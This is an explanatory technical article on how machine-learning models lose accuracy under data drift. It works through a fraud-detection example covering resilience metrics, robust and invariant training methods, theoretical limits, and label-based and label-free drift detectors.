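- The stability horizon is the longest time after training at which the model still has at least a fraction δ of the fresh model's accuracy: SH(t) = max{h ≥ 0 : g(t, t + h) ≥ δ}.
- The drift horizon is the time until changes in accuracy add up to more than a threshold λ. A running total starts at zero, and each period adds |A(t, t + h) − A(t, t)| − ε, where ε is a small allowance for chance. The total cannot go below zero.
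- The temporal adaptation score (TAS) is the model's average accuracy over the next n periods, divided by the average accuracy of fresh models over the same periods.

With an allowance of 2 points a day and a threshold of 15, an unrepaired Model A would reach its drift horizon on the first day after the drift (18 − 2 = 16) and Model B on the eighth (8 × 2 = 16). This measure doesn't divide by a fresh model's accuracy, so it cannot separate the model's staleness from the difficulty of the data. It also counts improvements in accuracy as drift.

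Iovine and colleagues tested several training methods on satellite images from Wild-Time, a benchmark that tests models on data collected after their training data. The task is to identify how land is used, for example as an airport or a hospital. Fine-tuning keeps training one network on each new year's images. Synaptic Intelligence does the same but limits changes to the parameters that mattered most in earlier years. MoCo learns image features by comparing images, and a classifier designed for data streams then uses those features.

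| Method | Accuracy, same year | Accuracy, later years | TAS | Stability horizon (δ = 0.6) | Drift horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 5.1 years | 6.4 years |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |
| MoCo | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% | 2.9 years | 6.1 years |

MoCo was the most accurate of the three in the year of training but lost accuracy fastest. Fine-tuning's horizon of about five years depends on a loose tolerance. Sixty per cent of 32.5% is 19.5%, so a model could pass while misclassifying about four images in five. In the shop, the same tolerance would allow accuracy to fall to 55%, and Model A would pass even on its worst day. The shop's floor of 85% corresponds to a δ of about 0.92.

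The test also covered only six years after training. Four of fine-tuning's ten stability horizons reached that limit, so the average of 5.1 years may be too low. Eight of the ten drift horizons were 7, a placeholder meaning that accuracy had not changed enough within six years. Iovine and colleagues interpret the similar drift horizons as a common limit of about six years, beyond which adaptation stops working, but the horizons may mostly reflect the length of the test.

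The comparison is reliable only if the fresh model is good. Fine-tuning was more accurate than Synaptic Intelligence on later images but had a lower TAS, partly because fresh Synaptic Intelligence models were weaker. A fresh model may also have too little training data. If the shop trained one on the first three days after the drift and it reached only 78%, g would be 0.95 and the stale Model A would look well adapted. The comparison would also have to wait for labels, and Iovine and colleagues intend their measures for use in retrospect.

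Their second dataset contains American high-school portraits from 1930 to 2013, which the models classify by gender. For training years around 1970, MoCo's accuracy was 99% on portraits from the training year and 77% on later ones, with a TAS of about 90%. Iovine and colleagues attribute the gap largely to harder data. But if 77% is about 90% of fresh models' accuracy, those models averaged about 86%. Harder portraits then account for roughly 13 of the 22 points lost, and the model's age for the other 9.

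### Shocks outside the record

A performance curve describes the response to one event, but people usually define resilience as a capacity to deal with surprises. Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024) criticise this mismatch in *Do we practice what we preach?*. They give the example of a flood that the dikes hold back, which leaves the pumps behind the dikes untested. Similarly, Model A's ten-day recovery shows that the shop can retrain when labels arrive within a week, but not how it would cope with a longer delay.

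Halekotte and colleagues recommend using several curves from disturbances of different kinds and sizes. The shop could replay old drifts and add invented ones, such as a larger drop or a week without labels. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* also suggests measuring durability, which can be the number of increasingly severe shocks from which a system still recovers.

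The shop should keep these curves separate, since Poulin and Kane warn that an average curve may resemble none of the real ones. Suppose accuracy falls by 18 points for ten days in two trials, immediately in one and after a ten-day delay in the other. The average curve shows a 9-point drop lasting 20 days, which has the same area as the drop in each trial but half the depth and twice the duration.

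Even for a single event, the resilience score depends on what the curve tracks. *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?* (2019) presents several curves for the near-collapse of the Oroville dam in 2017 and finds that the scores depend on the timescale and on whether the dam's function is defined as storing water or releasing it. The curves also don't represent the adaptive actions that saved the dam. The shop could likewise track the share of fraud it catches or the share of genuine customers it wrongly blocks. If fraudsters found a way past the classifier while genuine customers behaved as before, the share of fraud caught would plunge, but the share of genuine customers blocked would stay flat.

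## Building models that drift harms less

The same drift lowers Model A's accuracy by 18 points and Model B's by only 4. To build a model like B, engineers have to change the data it learns from or the patterns it relies on before the drift occurs. A toy example with two features shows the choice they face.

### A steady feature and a fickle one

Suppose the shop's classifier can use only two yes-or-no features of a purchase, each pointing to fraud or to a genuine order. The stable feature agrees with the true label 85% of the time in every period. The unstable feature, say whether the order comes from a device the shop has never seen, agrees with the label 95% of the time in the training data but only 60% of the time later, because fraudsters have learned to hijack customers' devices. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the two features err independently and that half of all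 purchases are fraudulent.

Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation, picks the function with the lowest average error on the training data. The fickle feature gives 5% errors and the steady one gives 15%, so ordinary training picks the fickle feature. Combining the two doesn't help. When they disagree in the training data, the fickle feature is right 77% of the time, so the best combined rule for that data always follows it. After the drift, the steady feature is right in 79% of the disagreements.

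| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the drift | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the fickle feature | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Follow the steady feature | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A method that minimises the worst-case error picks the steady feature, which keeps the shop's accuracy exactly at its floor of 85%. Before the drift, this choice lowers accuracy by 10 points, which means 1,000 more wrong decisions a day. After the drift, it prevents 2,500 wrong decisions a day. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often drift occurs and how long repairs take.

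A model can predict well for years from features that later become unreliable. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It performed remarkably well in 2008, but in 2013 its estimate was double the true figure.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) builds the worst case into training. It replaces the average loss on the training data with the worst expected loss over a set of distributions:

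min over θ of { max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] }

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss (a number that measures how wrong a prediction is), and 𝒬 is the set of distributions the engineers want to be ready for. The training algorithm finds the distribution in 𝒬 on which the current model does worst, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss there, and repeats both steps until it makes no further progress.

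If 𝒬 contains the toy case's two periods, the worst-case method selects the steady feature. But the engineers must choose 𝒬 before they have data from the later period, and the result depends on that choice. A natural choice is every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved that this choice fails for a common family of distances when the loss is the error rate. The worst-case method then ranks classifiers exactly as ordinary training does, as long as their worst-case error stays below 100%.

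The toy case shows why. Suppose 𝒬 allows any purchase to become up to five times as common as in the training data. In the worst distribution, the purchases that the model gets wrong become five times as common. The error rate rises from 5% to 25% for the fickle feature and from 15% to 75% for the steady one, so the fickle feature still has the lower worst-case error. The set is too broad, because it includes distributions in which the steady feature fails far more often than it ever has. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend building assumptions about the drift's structure into the set.

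In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) do this by dividing the training data into groups, by label and by a feature they suspect, and letting 𝒬 contain every mixture of the groups. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its groups, so it never exceeds the loss on the worst group, and training only has to reduce that loss.

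In the toy case, one group could contain the purchases where the fickle feature agrees with the label, and the other group the rest. A model that follows the fickle feature makes no errors in the first group and is wrong on every purchase in the second, while a model that follows the steady feature has a 15% error rate in both. Worst-group training therefore picks the steady feature without data from after the drift. The later period is a 60/40 mixture of the same two groups. The method works here because someone suspected the fickle feature and could sort the training examples by whether it agreed with the label.

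Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network was 97.3% accurate on average but only 60.0% accurate on its worst group. Worst-group training alone raised that to 76.9% but hardly helped on two other datasets. Large networks can memorise every training example, including the rare ones, which leaves no loss to reduce in any group.

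A strong penalty on large parameters prevents this memorising. With the penalty, worst-group training reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group and 96.6% on average. Worst-group accuracy rose by almost 25 points while average accuracy fell by less than one point, a much better trade-off than in the toy case. The trade-off depends on how well the stable features predict the label. A bird's shape identifies it almost as well as the background does, whereas the shop's stable feature is much weaker than its unstable one.

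### Relations that hold across environments

Invariant learning requires data from several environments, such as countries or periods, and looks for patterns that hold in all of them, so nobody has to name a suspect feature. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes one form of the goal as finding a subset Z of the features for which P(Y|Z) is the same in every environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) applies the idea to features that the network learns. Its method, IRM, seeks a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

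Its standard demonstration uses coloured images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, but the researchers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They then colour each image red or green. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reports that colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. A model that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on average in training and wrong 90% of the time in the test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports the same 90% test error for ordinary training in a version that reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. A model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every environment, so, as in the toy case, the stable model is 10 points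 less accurate before the change.

Invariant learning can reject colour because colour's reliability differs between the two training environments. The shop's training data would need to show a similar difference. Suppose the fickle feature agreed with the label 97% of the time in the first half of the data and 93% in the second. Invariant learning would reject it and keep the steady feature. Worst-case training over the same two halves would keep the fickle feature, because its error in the worse half is only 7%, against 15% for the steady one. If the fickle feature had agreed with the label 95% of the time in every past period, neither method could have distinguished it from a feature that would stay that reliable.

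The shop can also look for stable features with simpler tools, by measuring how well each feature predicts fraud in each past month, dropping those whose relation to fraud keeps shifting, and training on the rest. *Disentangled Double Machine Learning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) describes a more elaborate procedure, which estimates each feature's causal effect on the label and keeps the features whose effects are large and stable across the source data. Engineers can sometimes turn a fast-changing feature into a slow-changing one. For example, dividing the purchase amount in euros by the customer's usual spending removes the effect of inflation.

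The case for causal features is that a cause should keep its influence when circumstances change, while a mere correlation may disappear. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, using 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. On every task, models that used all the available features were more accurate than models that used only causal ones, both in the domain they were trained on and in new domains. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new domain. Nastl and Hardt conclude that practitioners might as well train the best model they can on all the available features.

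*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the supposedly causal features had undergone concept drift, and that Nastl and Hardt had not checked their stability before including them. It also attributes part of the all-features models' advantage to features that were stable but not causal. This weakens the case against causal features, but it also makes the method harder to use, because a feature with a plausible causal explanation may still be unstable. The shop has to measure each feature's stability, and it can do so only on past data.

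Even an accurate list of unstable features may not be worth using. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) identifies datasets in which the training correlation reverses or weakens enough as the right tests for such methods. In the toy case, the unstable feature's agreement would have to fall below 85%. If it fell from 95% to 88%, the shop would still do better using it.

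### Robust training on natural drift

In 2022, *Wild-Time* tested 13 training methods on data that had changed naturally over several years, unlike the artificial coloured digits and pasted birds. It covers six tasks: classifying portraits by gender, satellite images by land use, news headlines by topic and scientific papers by field, and predicting hospital patients' deaths and readmissions. Yao and colleagues trained each model on the earlier years and tested it on the later ones. They cut the training years into overlapping windows to supply the environments that the robust methods need.

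The table compares ordinary training with three of these methods. Group DRO is the worst-group method, here with time windows as the groups. CORAL makes the network's internal features similar across windows. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except those for predicting deaths, which are AUROC.

| Task | Ordinary, training years | Ordinary, later years | Group DRO, later years | IRM, later years | CORAL, later years |
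|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.5 |
| Land use | 58.1 | 54.1 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 49.4 |
| Readmissions | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.1 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Deaths | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| Headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| Scientific papers | 53.8 | 45.9 | 39.1 | 35.8 | 42.3 |

The robust methods beat ordinary training in only 4 of the 18 comparisons. Three of those wins were on predicting deaths, and they could be due to chance, because the score of ordinary training there had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs. On land use and scientific papers, the robust methods lost between 4 and 10 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that no existing method was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

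The toy case suggests one reason. When the groups are windows of past time, the worst case is a mixture of past windows, and the later years may lie outside all such mixtures. Invariant learning can in principle handle data outside these mixtures, but it also discards features that vary somewhat and remain useful. The benchmark includes only gradual drift, so it doesn't show how these methods would cope with abrupt drift like the shop's.

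In 2025, *Temporal Generalization* compared Group DRO, IRM, CORAL and several other methods on four of the same datasets, and again none was consistently best.

### Broad data and pretraining

A simpler approach is to keep ordinary training but use more varied data. If more than about 29% of the shop's training data came from periods like the later one, the fickle feature's average agreement would fall below 85%, and ordinary training would produce a model that uses the steady feature instead. Data from other countries or earlier waves of fraud might work if the fickle feature was already weak there.

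Pretraining takes this approach to an extreme. Engineers train a large network on a broad collection of images or text, then use it for a narrower task. They may adjust the whole network to the task, or keep it fixed as a "frozen encoder" and train only a small classifier on its outputs. They hope that patterns learned from very varied data depend less on any one time period.

Holzinger and Colletti compared frozen encoders with networks of other designs on three datasets:

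- 37,921 American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, which the models classify by sex
- 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, for which the models predict the number of stars
- titles and abstracts of scientific papers from 2000 to 2025, which the models assign to seven fields

They trained each model on all data up to a given period, tested it on every period, and repeated this for every possible cut-off. The decay is the average performance on the cut-off period itself minus the average on later periods. On the portraits they compared 12 networks trained from scratch with 9 frozen encoders. Four of the 21 show the pattern:

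| Model | Accuracy, cut-off year | Accuracy, later years | Decay | Share of margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 points | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 points | 31% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 points | 50% |
| Small multilayer perceptron | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 points | 37% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the most accurate models degraded fastest and that frozen encoders declined more gradually. They argue that a powerful network learns fine details specific to the period it was trained on, which go out of date first. A convolutional network builds its features from small regions of the image, while a multilayer perceptron has no built-in representation of where pixels lie relative to each other. Maps of the most influential pixels show that the convolutional network relied mainly on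 the eyes, while the perceptron used pixels from across the whole frame.

However, a model that decays less can still be less accurate on later data. The eight models that decayed most on the portraits were also the eight most accurate on later years. All nine frozen encoders scored between 58% and 71% on those years, against 79% for the large convolutional network. A weak model's accuracy also has less room to fall before it reaches chance, which is 50% on this task. The steadiest frozen encoder lost half of its margin over chance, while the convolutional network lost a third.

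*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines robustness as consistency between training and test results, whatever their level. By that definition, the small perceptron is the most robust model. But with a floor of 75%, it would fail from the start, while the convolutional network would stay above the floor on average.

Frozen encoders also resist decay less consistently than the overall averages suggest. Among models trained on portraits up to 1944, frozen encoders lost 21 points on average and convolutional networks lost 17. For models trained up to 1978, every family did better on later portraits than on those of 1978, which lowers the overall average losses. On scientific papers, two frozen encoders, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, lost 6.5 and 7.3 points, more than any other model, while most models lost about 3. On the reviews, however,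 DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest model.

The recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, fitted their own period closely and usually predicted later reviews better than a simpler model that ignores word order. The one real exception came when the training data ended in early 2014. The simpler model then had the lower error on later reviews, 0.99 against 1.10 on a balanced squared-error scale, and frozen encoders did worst, at 1.35. A closely fitted model can therefore become less accurate than a simpler one if it stays in use long enough.

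Pretraining looks more useful when engineers fine-tune the network for the task. In *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2-B, a pretrained image network, on portraits from 1930 to 1969, and it was 86% accurate on portraits from 1970 to 2013. In Holzinger and Colletti's tests, a smaller, frozen version of DINOv2 reached only 72% on later portraits, even though its training data ran to 1978. The difference in size may explain part of the gap.

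Larger pretrained models also helped. On headlines, the error after ordinary fine-tuning was 29.2% with a language model of 66 million parameters and 19.3% with LLaMA-3, which has 8 billion. On scientific papers, the error fell from 54.1% to 43.5%. But the test headlines date from 2016 to 2018 and the test papers from 2017 to 2022, while LLaMA-3 came out in 2024 and was very probably trained on text from those years, so some of its apparent resistance to drift may come from exposure to the test period. Holzinger and Colletti likewise attribute the small decay on scientific papers partly to an encoder already trained on the later vocabulary. A fraud team doesn't have this advantage, because no encoder has been trained on next year's frauds.

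### Following a trend

The methods so far look for something that stays the same. If the data change in an orderly way, a model can instead learn the direction of the change and continue it. Cai and colleagues start from a pretrained network with weights W and add an update that depends on the date t:

W(t) = W + B · F(t) · A

The thin matrices B and A stay the same over time, and only F(t), a small square matrix, changes. In the main version, F(t) = exp(tK), where K is another small matrix. Training fits A, B and K to all past periods together. Engineers can then get a model for a future date by putting that date into the formula, without any new data.

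On the portraits, this method cut a larger network's later error from 12.5% to 6.1%, a strong result given the general finding of *Wild-Time*. The gains were smaller with LLaMA-3, whose error fell only from 19.3% to 19.0% on headlines and from 43.5% to 42.6% on scientific papers. Plain fine-tuning on one year after another did better on the papers, with an error of 41.8%. The method did best on artificial data that rotated by exactly 18 degrees in each period, with errors of 0.6% to 2.4%.

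*Temporal Generalization* found no such benefit with a cruder method, which extends the latest change in all of a network's parameters. The resulting model did worse than the latest trained model. Even when the researchers used future data to tune the size of the step, the best step was sometimes backwards. The results differ partly because Cai and colleagues fit one small trend to the whole history instead of extending the last change in millions of parameters. They also assume that each period leads smoothly to the next. Hairstyles and clothing may come close to this over forty years, but fraud does not when fraudsters abandon a tactic as soon as it stops working.

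### A limit on every fixed model

Some drift defeats every fixed model, however its builders trained it. The argument has three premises:

1. Two futures are possible, and the builders do not know which will come.
2. In a share m of cases, the model receives the same inputs in both futures, but the correct labels are opposite.
3. The model is fixed, so it gives the same answer to the same input in either future.

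If the correct answer differs between two possible futures in a share m of all cases, any model will get each of those cases wrong in at least one future. Its error rates in the two futures, e₁ and e₂, therefore satisfy e₁ + e₂ ≥ m, so the larger is at least m/2. Answering those cases at random does not help, because a coin toss gives an expected error of m/2 in both futures. Using the date does not help either if both futures could arrive on the same date.

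The shop's 85% accuracy floor allows errors on 15% of purchases, so no fixed model can guarantee that floor if the labels of more than 30% of purchases might change. If 40% might change, every fixed model will misclassify at least 20% of purchases in at least one of the possible futures.

The inequality also works in reverse, since the two error rates of any fixed model add up to at least m. Treat "no drift" and "drift" as the two futures. Model B is wrong on 10% of purchases without the drift and 14% with it, so at most 24% of purchases can have changed label. The limit then requires an error rate of no more than 12% in the worse period, and Model A's 26% is far above that. Most of Model A's failure was therefore not inevitable. The same calculation for ordinary training on the *Wild-Time* portraits gives at most 2.0% + 20.5% = 22.5%. The limit accounts for no more than about 11% errors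 in the worse period, so it cannot explain all of the 20.5%. (If an input is more common in one future than in the other, m counts it at the lower frequency.)

How often real drift satisfies the premises depends mostly on the second premise. The third holds for every fixed model by definition. The first is hard to rule out because, as *Temporal Generalization* points out, the future can be arbitrarily different unless we make strong assumptions about how the data change. But a future that is merely conceivable may be too unlikely to plan for.

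Pure covariate shift never satisfies the second premise, since each input keeps its label and m is zero. A model can still fail under covariate shift, but better data could have prevented the failure. Label shift can reverse the best decision only in cases near the threshold. For example, the shop's express-delivery orders have a 53% chance of fraud at one time and 45% at another. Any fixed decision on these orders is wrong at one of the two times, but it adds only 6 or 10 errors per 100 such orders at that time. A rise in the chance of fraud from 10% to 40% would not change the best decision.

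Concept drift can satisfy the premise almost fully. Yao and colleagues report that "neural network attack" was at first a popular keyword among security researchers and gradually became more common in machine learning, so similar titles came to belong to a different field. Instacart's empty shelves in 2020 are another example. Fraud detection is especially exposed, because fraudsters try to make their orders look like those of good customers. Little is known about how large m usually is in practice, and it probably varies a great deal between tasks.

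The shop can reduce m by recording more about each purchase, because the second premise concerns only what the model receives. An order from a hijacked account may look exactly like a loyal customer's until the shop adds a feature for whether somebody changed the password that morning. If no such feature exists, the remaining option is to change the model, or how the shop uses it, after the drift. To do that, the shop must first notice that something has gone wrong.

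## Detecting that a model has failed

The shop cannot start repairing Model A until somebody knows that it has failed, so every recovery time includes the time to detection.

### Three separate questions

An operator has to ask whether the data have changed, whether performance has fallen, and whether the fall is worth acting on. Changed data do not necessarily reduce performance, and a fall in performance is not necessarily large enough to act on. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the earlier and later halves of a public set of 590,000 card transactions. Of the 428 features, 190 had clearly shifted, but performance on the task did not fall consistently.

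Performance can also fall without giving the operator a good reason to intervene. Model B's drop from 90% to 86% is real, but 86% is still above the floor. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, simulated a model that ranks up to 100 American stocks, with a rule that stopped trading when its recent rankings had been poor. The rule's signal separated bad days from good ones with an AUROC of 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet adding the rule and a cap on uncertain positions lowered the strategy's Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) from 2.73 to 1.88, and reduced the largest loss in a crisis only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

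### Detectors that use labels

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*, watches the model's error rate. After each labelled prediction it updates the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of labelled predictions. It also stores p_min and s_min, the values from the moment when p + s was lowest. DDM then has two levels:

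- It gives a warning when p + s ≥ p_min + 2 · s_min.
- It declares a drift when p + s ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min.

If a warning leads to a declared drift, the next model trains only on the examples since the warning.

Suppose Model A has made 2,500 labelled predictions with an 8% error rate. Then s_min is 0.54 percentage points and the drift level is 8% + 3 × 0.54%, or about 9.6%. When the error rate among new purchases jumps to 26%, the running rate climbs slowly because it still includes the 2,500 old cases. It reaches the warning level after about 77 labelled cases and the drift level after about 160, which is 23 minutes of traffic.

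A longer history makes DDM slower. After 60 quiet days the running rate would include 600,000 cases, and the same jump would take about 2,340 new cases, or more than five hours, to trigger the alarm. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) avoids most of this delay. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to choose its own window of recent data. ADWIN splits the window into an older and a newer part, at many possible points, and compares the mean error of the two parts. If the means differ by more than a threshold ε, it raises an alarm and discards the older data. In the basic version,

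ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With δ = 0.002, ADWIN would detect Model A's jump after about 265 new cases if the window held 2,500 old ones, and after about 325 if it held 600,000. Smaller drops take much longer to detect, because the number of new cases needed grows with the inverse square of the drop. With 600,000 old cases in the window, detecting Model B's four-point drop would take about 6,600 new cases, or 16 hours.

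These differences hardly matter to a shop whose labels arrive after seven days. Model A makes about 29 extra errors in the 23 minutes DDM needs to detect the failure, but 12,600 in the week before the first label arrives. Sadeghian and colleagues explain that when labels are delayed, any measure that needs them lags by the full delay, while measures of the inputs are up to date.

### Watching inputs and outputs

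The most common label-free monitors compare recent inputs with older ones, one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. With 10,000 purchases on each of two days, a gap of only 2 percentage points is significant at the 5% level, so a busy shop will find "significant" changes almost constantly. The population stability index (PSI) measures the size of a change instead. It sorts a feature into bins and adds up

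PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the old share of cases in bin i and aᵢ the new share. If new accounts rise from 10% to 30% of orders, the PSI is 0.27, above the customary alarm level of 0.2. The classifier may still handle those orders perfectly well. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the general point that tests on single features take no account of the model's performance, and can therefore be too sensitive.

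Other monitors track the model's outputs, such as the distribution of its fraud scores or the share of orders it blocks. They ignore changes in features the model barely uses, which removes some false alarms. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), written at American Express, adapts control charts from factory quality control to very large sets of unlabelled predictions.

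A score that combines several monitors can still react to harmless change. Solozobov combined four monitors into one severity score and added artificial damage to the inputs of the 1.37 million consumer loans. The raw PSI values separated the damage from the loan market's ordinary drift. In the later years the combined score did not, because ordinary drift alone had already pushed it to its maximum.

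### Estimating accuracy without labels

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the model's current accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains importance weighting, which gives old labelled cases more weight if cases like them have become more common. Suppose Model A was 95% accurate on orders from established accounts and 80% on orders from new ones. When new accounts made up a fifth of orders, its overall accuracy was 92%. If they now make up half, the estimate is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%. The calculation assumes that accuracy within each group has stayed the same, which usually means assuming that P(Y|X) has not changed.

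Confidence offers another route. A classifier gives each answer a probability, and if those probabilities are honest, their average equals the accuracy. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers first correct the probabilities on old labelled data:

- Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that average confidence matches accuracy.
- Difference of confidences subtracts the gap between the two. If confidence averaged 95% when accuracy was 92%, it takes 3 points off every later average.
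- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) finds the confidence level that 92% of the old cases exceeded. The share of new cases above that level is the new estimate.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced ATC and found it two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, compared these methods on 197 shifted image datasets. Most contained small photographs with artificial corruptions, and seven contained skin-lesion images from other institutions. Because the training data had many more examples of some classes than of others, they also tested versions of the methods that correct for each class separately. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

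| Method | One correction for all classes | A correction for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 4.45 | 2.93 |

An estimate that is off by three points would still show a fall like Model A's, but it could easily be wrong about whether Model B is above the floor. The estimates were much worse for sensitivity, the share of a class that the model finds (for a fraud team, the share of frauds caught). Even with a correction for each class, they were off by 15 points on average.

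When these estimates are wrong, they also tend to be too high, which can hide a failure. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) analyses why average confidence overstates performance after a shift. A detector may start confidently assigning targets to the wrong class, which keeps average confidence high but changes the share of predictions in each class. Checking the mix of predicted classes therefore helps too. In a broad comparison, *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) found that measures combining confidence with the spread of predictions across classes generally did best.

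### Drift that leaves no trace

No refinement of these methods can detect every failure. The argument has three premises:

1. The monitor receives only the inputs and quantities computed from them, such as the model's scores and confidence.
2. The drift changes P(Y|X) but not P(X). The relations among the features and the order of the cases also stay as they were.
3. The model is fixed, so the same inputs give the same scores.

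Under these premises, the unlabelled data have the same probability distribution before and after the drift, so any alarm rule based on them fires equally often in both periods. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm on an ordinary day still has a 1% chance of an alarm on a day when every prediction is wrong, and more unlabelled data will not change that. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) credits the point to a 2010 paper by Indrė Žliobaitė.

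Sanderink states a more general limit, which also covers drifts that move the inputs a little. For any label-free monitor,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ d

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same event. If d is 0.1 for a day's data, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the drift on at most 15% of days.

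Experiments support the argument. Sanderink averaged a score for expected error over batches of 10,000 photographs. The average identified batches containing corrupted images with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500.

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial drifts at random points in seven real datasets, with 50 trials for each dataset and type of drift. They scored detectors by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most drifts and most of its alarms are right. ABCD(X), a detector that monitors only the inputs, scored 0.98 when the features abruptly changed places and 0.00 when one class took another's label. It also scored only 0.02 when the researchers removed every case with an above-median value of one feature, which shows that an input monitor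 can miss a drift even when the inputs change.

How much the limit matters in practice depends on the second premise. Concept drift often changes the inputs too. For example, fraudsters who change tactics place different orders. But if 4% of purchases are fraudulent and the genuine ones stay the same, even a complete change of tactics cannot change any kind of purchase's share of the total by more than 4 percentage points. A sale or a holiday can easily cause a larger shift.

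Even a clear change in the inputs doesn't show whether the model is performing worse. In two of Solozobov's tests, the inputs changed identically but the labels changed in only one, and no label-free monitor could tell the two apart. Methods that aim to flag only harmful changes must therefore assume something about how the labels behave. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes one such method, D3M, which detects harmful changes from disagreement between models. It guarantees few false alarms on harmless changes and reliable detection of harmful ones, but only under such assumptions. Its detection rates varied noticeably from run to run.

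### Getting some answers early

The shop can detect failure directly by paying for a few labels. Suppose investigators check 50 purchases a day, chosen at random from all purchases, including those the model approved. They would expect to find four wrong decisions a day when the error rate is 8%, and 13 after the drift. If the shop sounds an alarm at ten or more, it will get a false alarm about once every six months and have an 87% chance of detecting Model A's failure on the first day. At five minutes a purchase, the checks take about four hours a day.

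The early alarm lets the shop limit the harm almost a week sooner, for instance by sending more orders to reviewers. It does not shorten the wait for retraining data, because fifty labels a day are too few to train a new classifier. The method also requires investigators to determine within a day whether an order is fraudulent, but some frauds come to light only when the cardholder complains.

Detecting small drops in accuracy or measuring performance on rare events takes many labels. To measure an accuracy near 85% to within 2 points, with 95% confidence, the shop would need about 1,225 labels, or 100 hours of checking. If 4% of purchases are fraudulent, a day's sample of 50 contains two frauds on average, which is far too few to estimate the share of frauds caught. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) shows how to estimate such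 rates by combining a small labelled sample with predictions for unlabelled cases, using the labelled cases to correct errors in those predictions.

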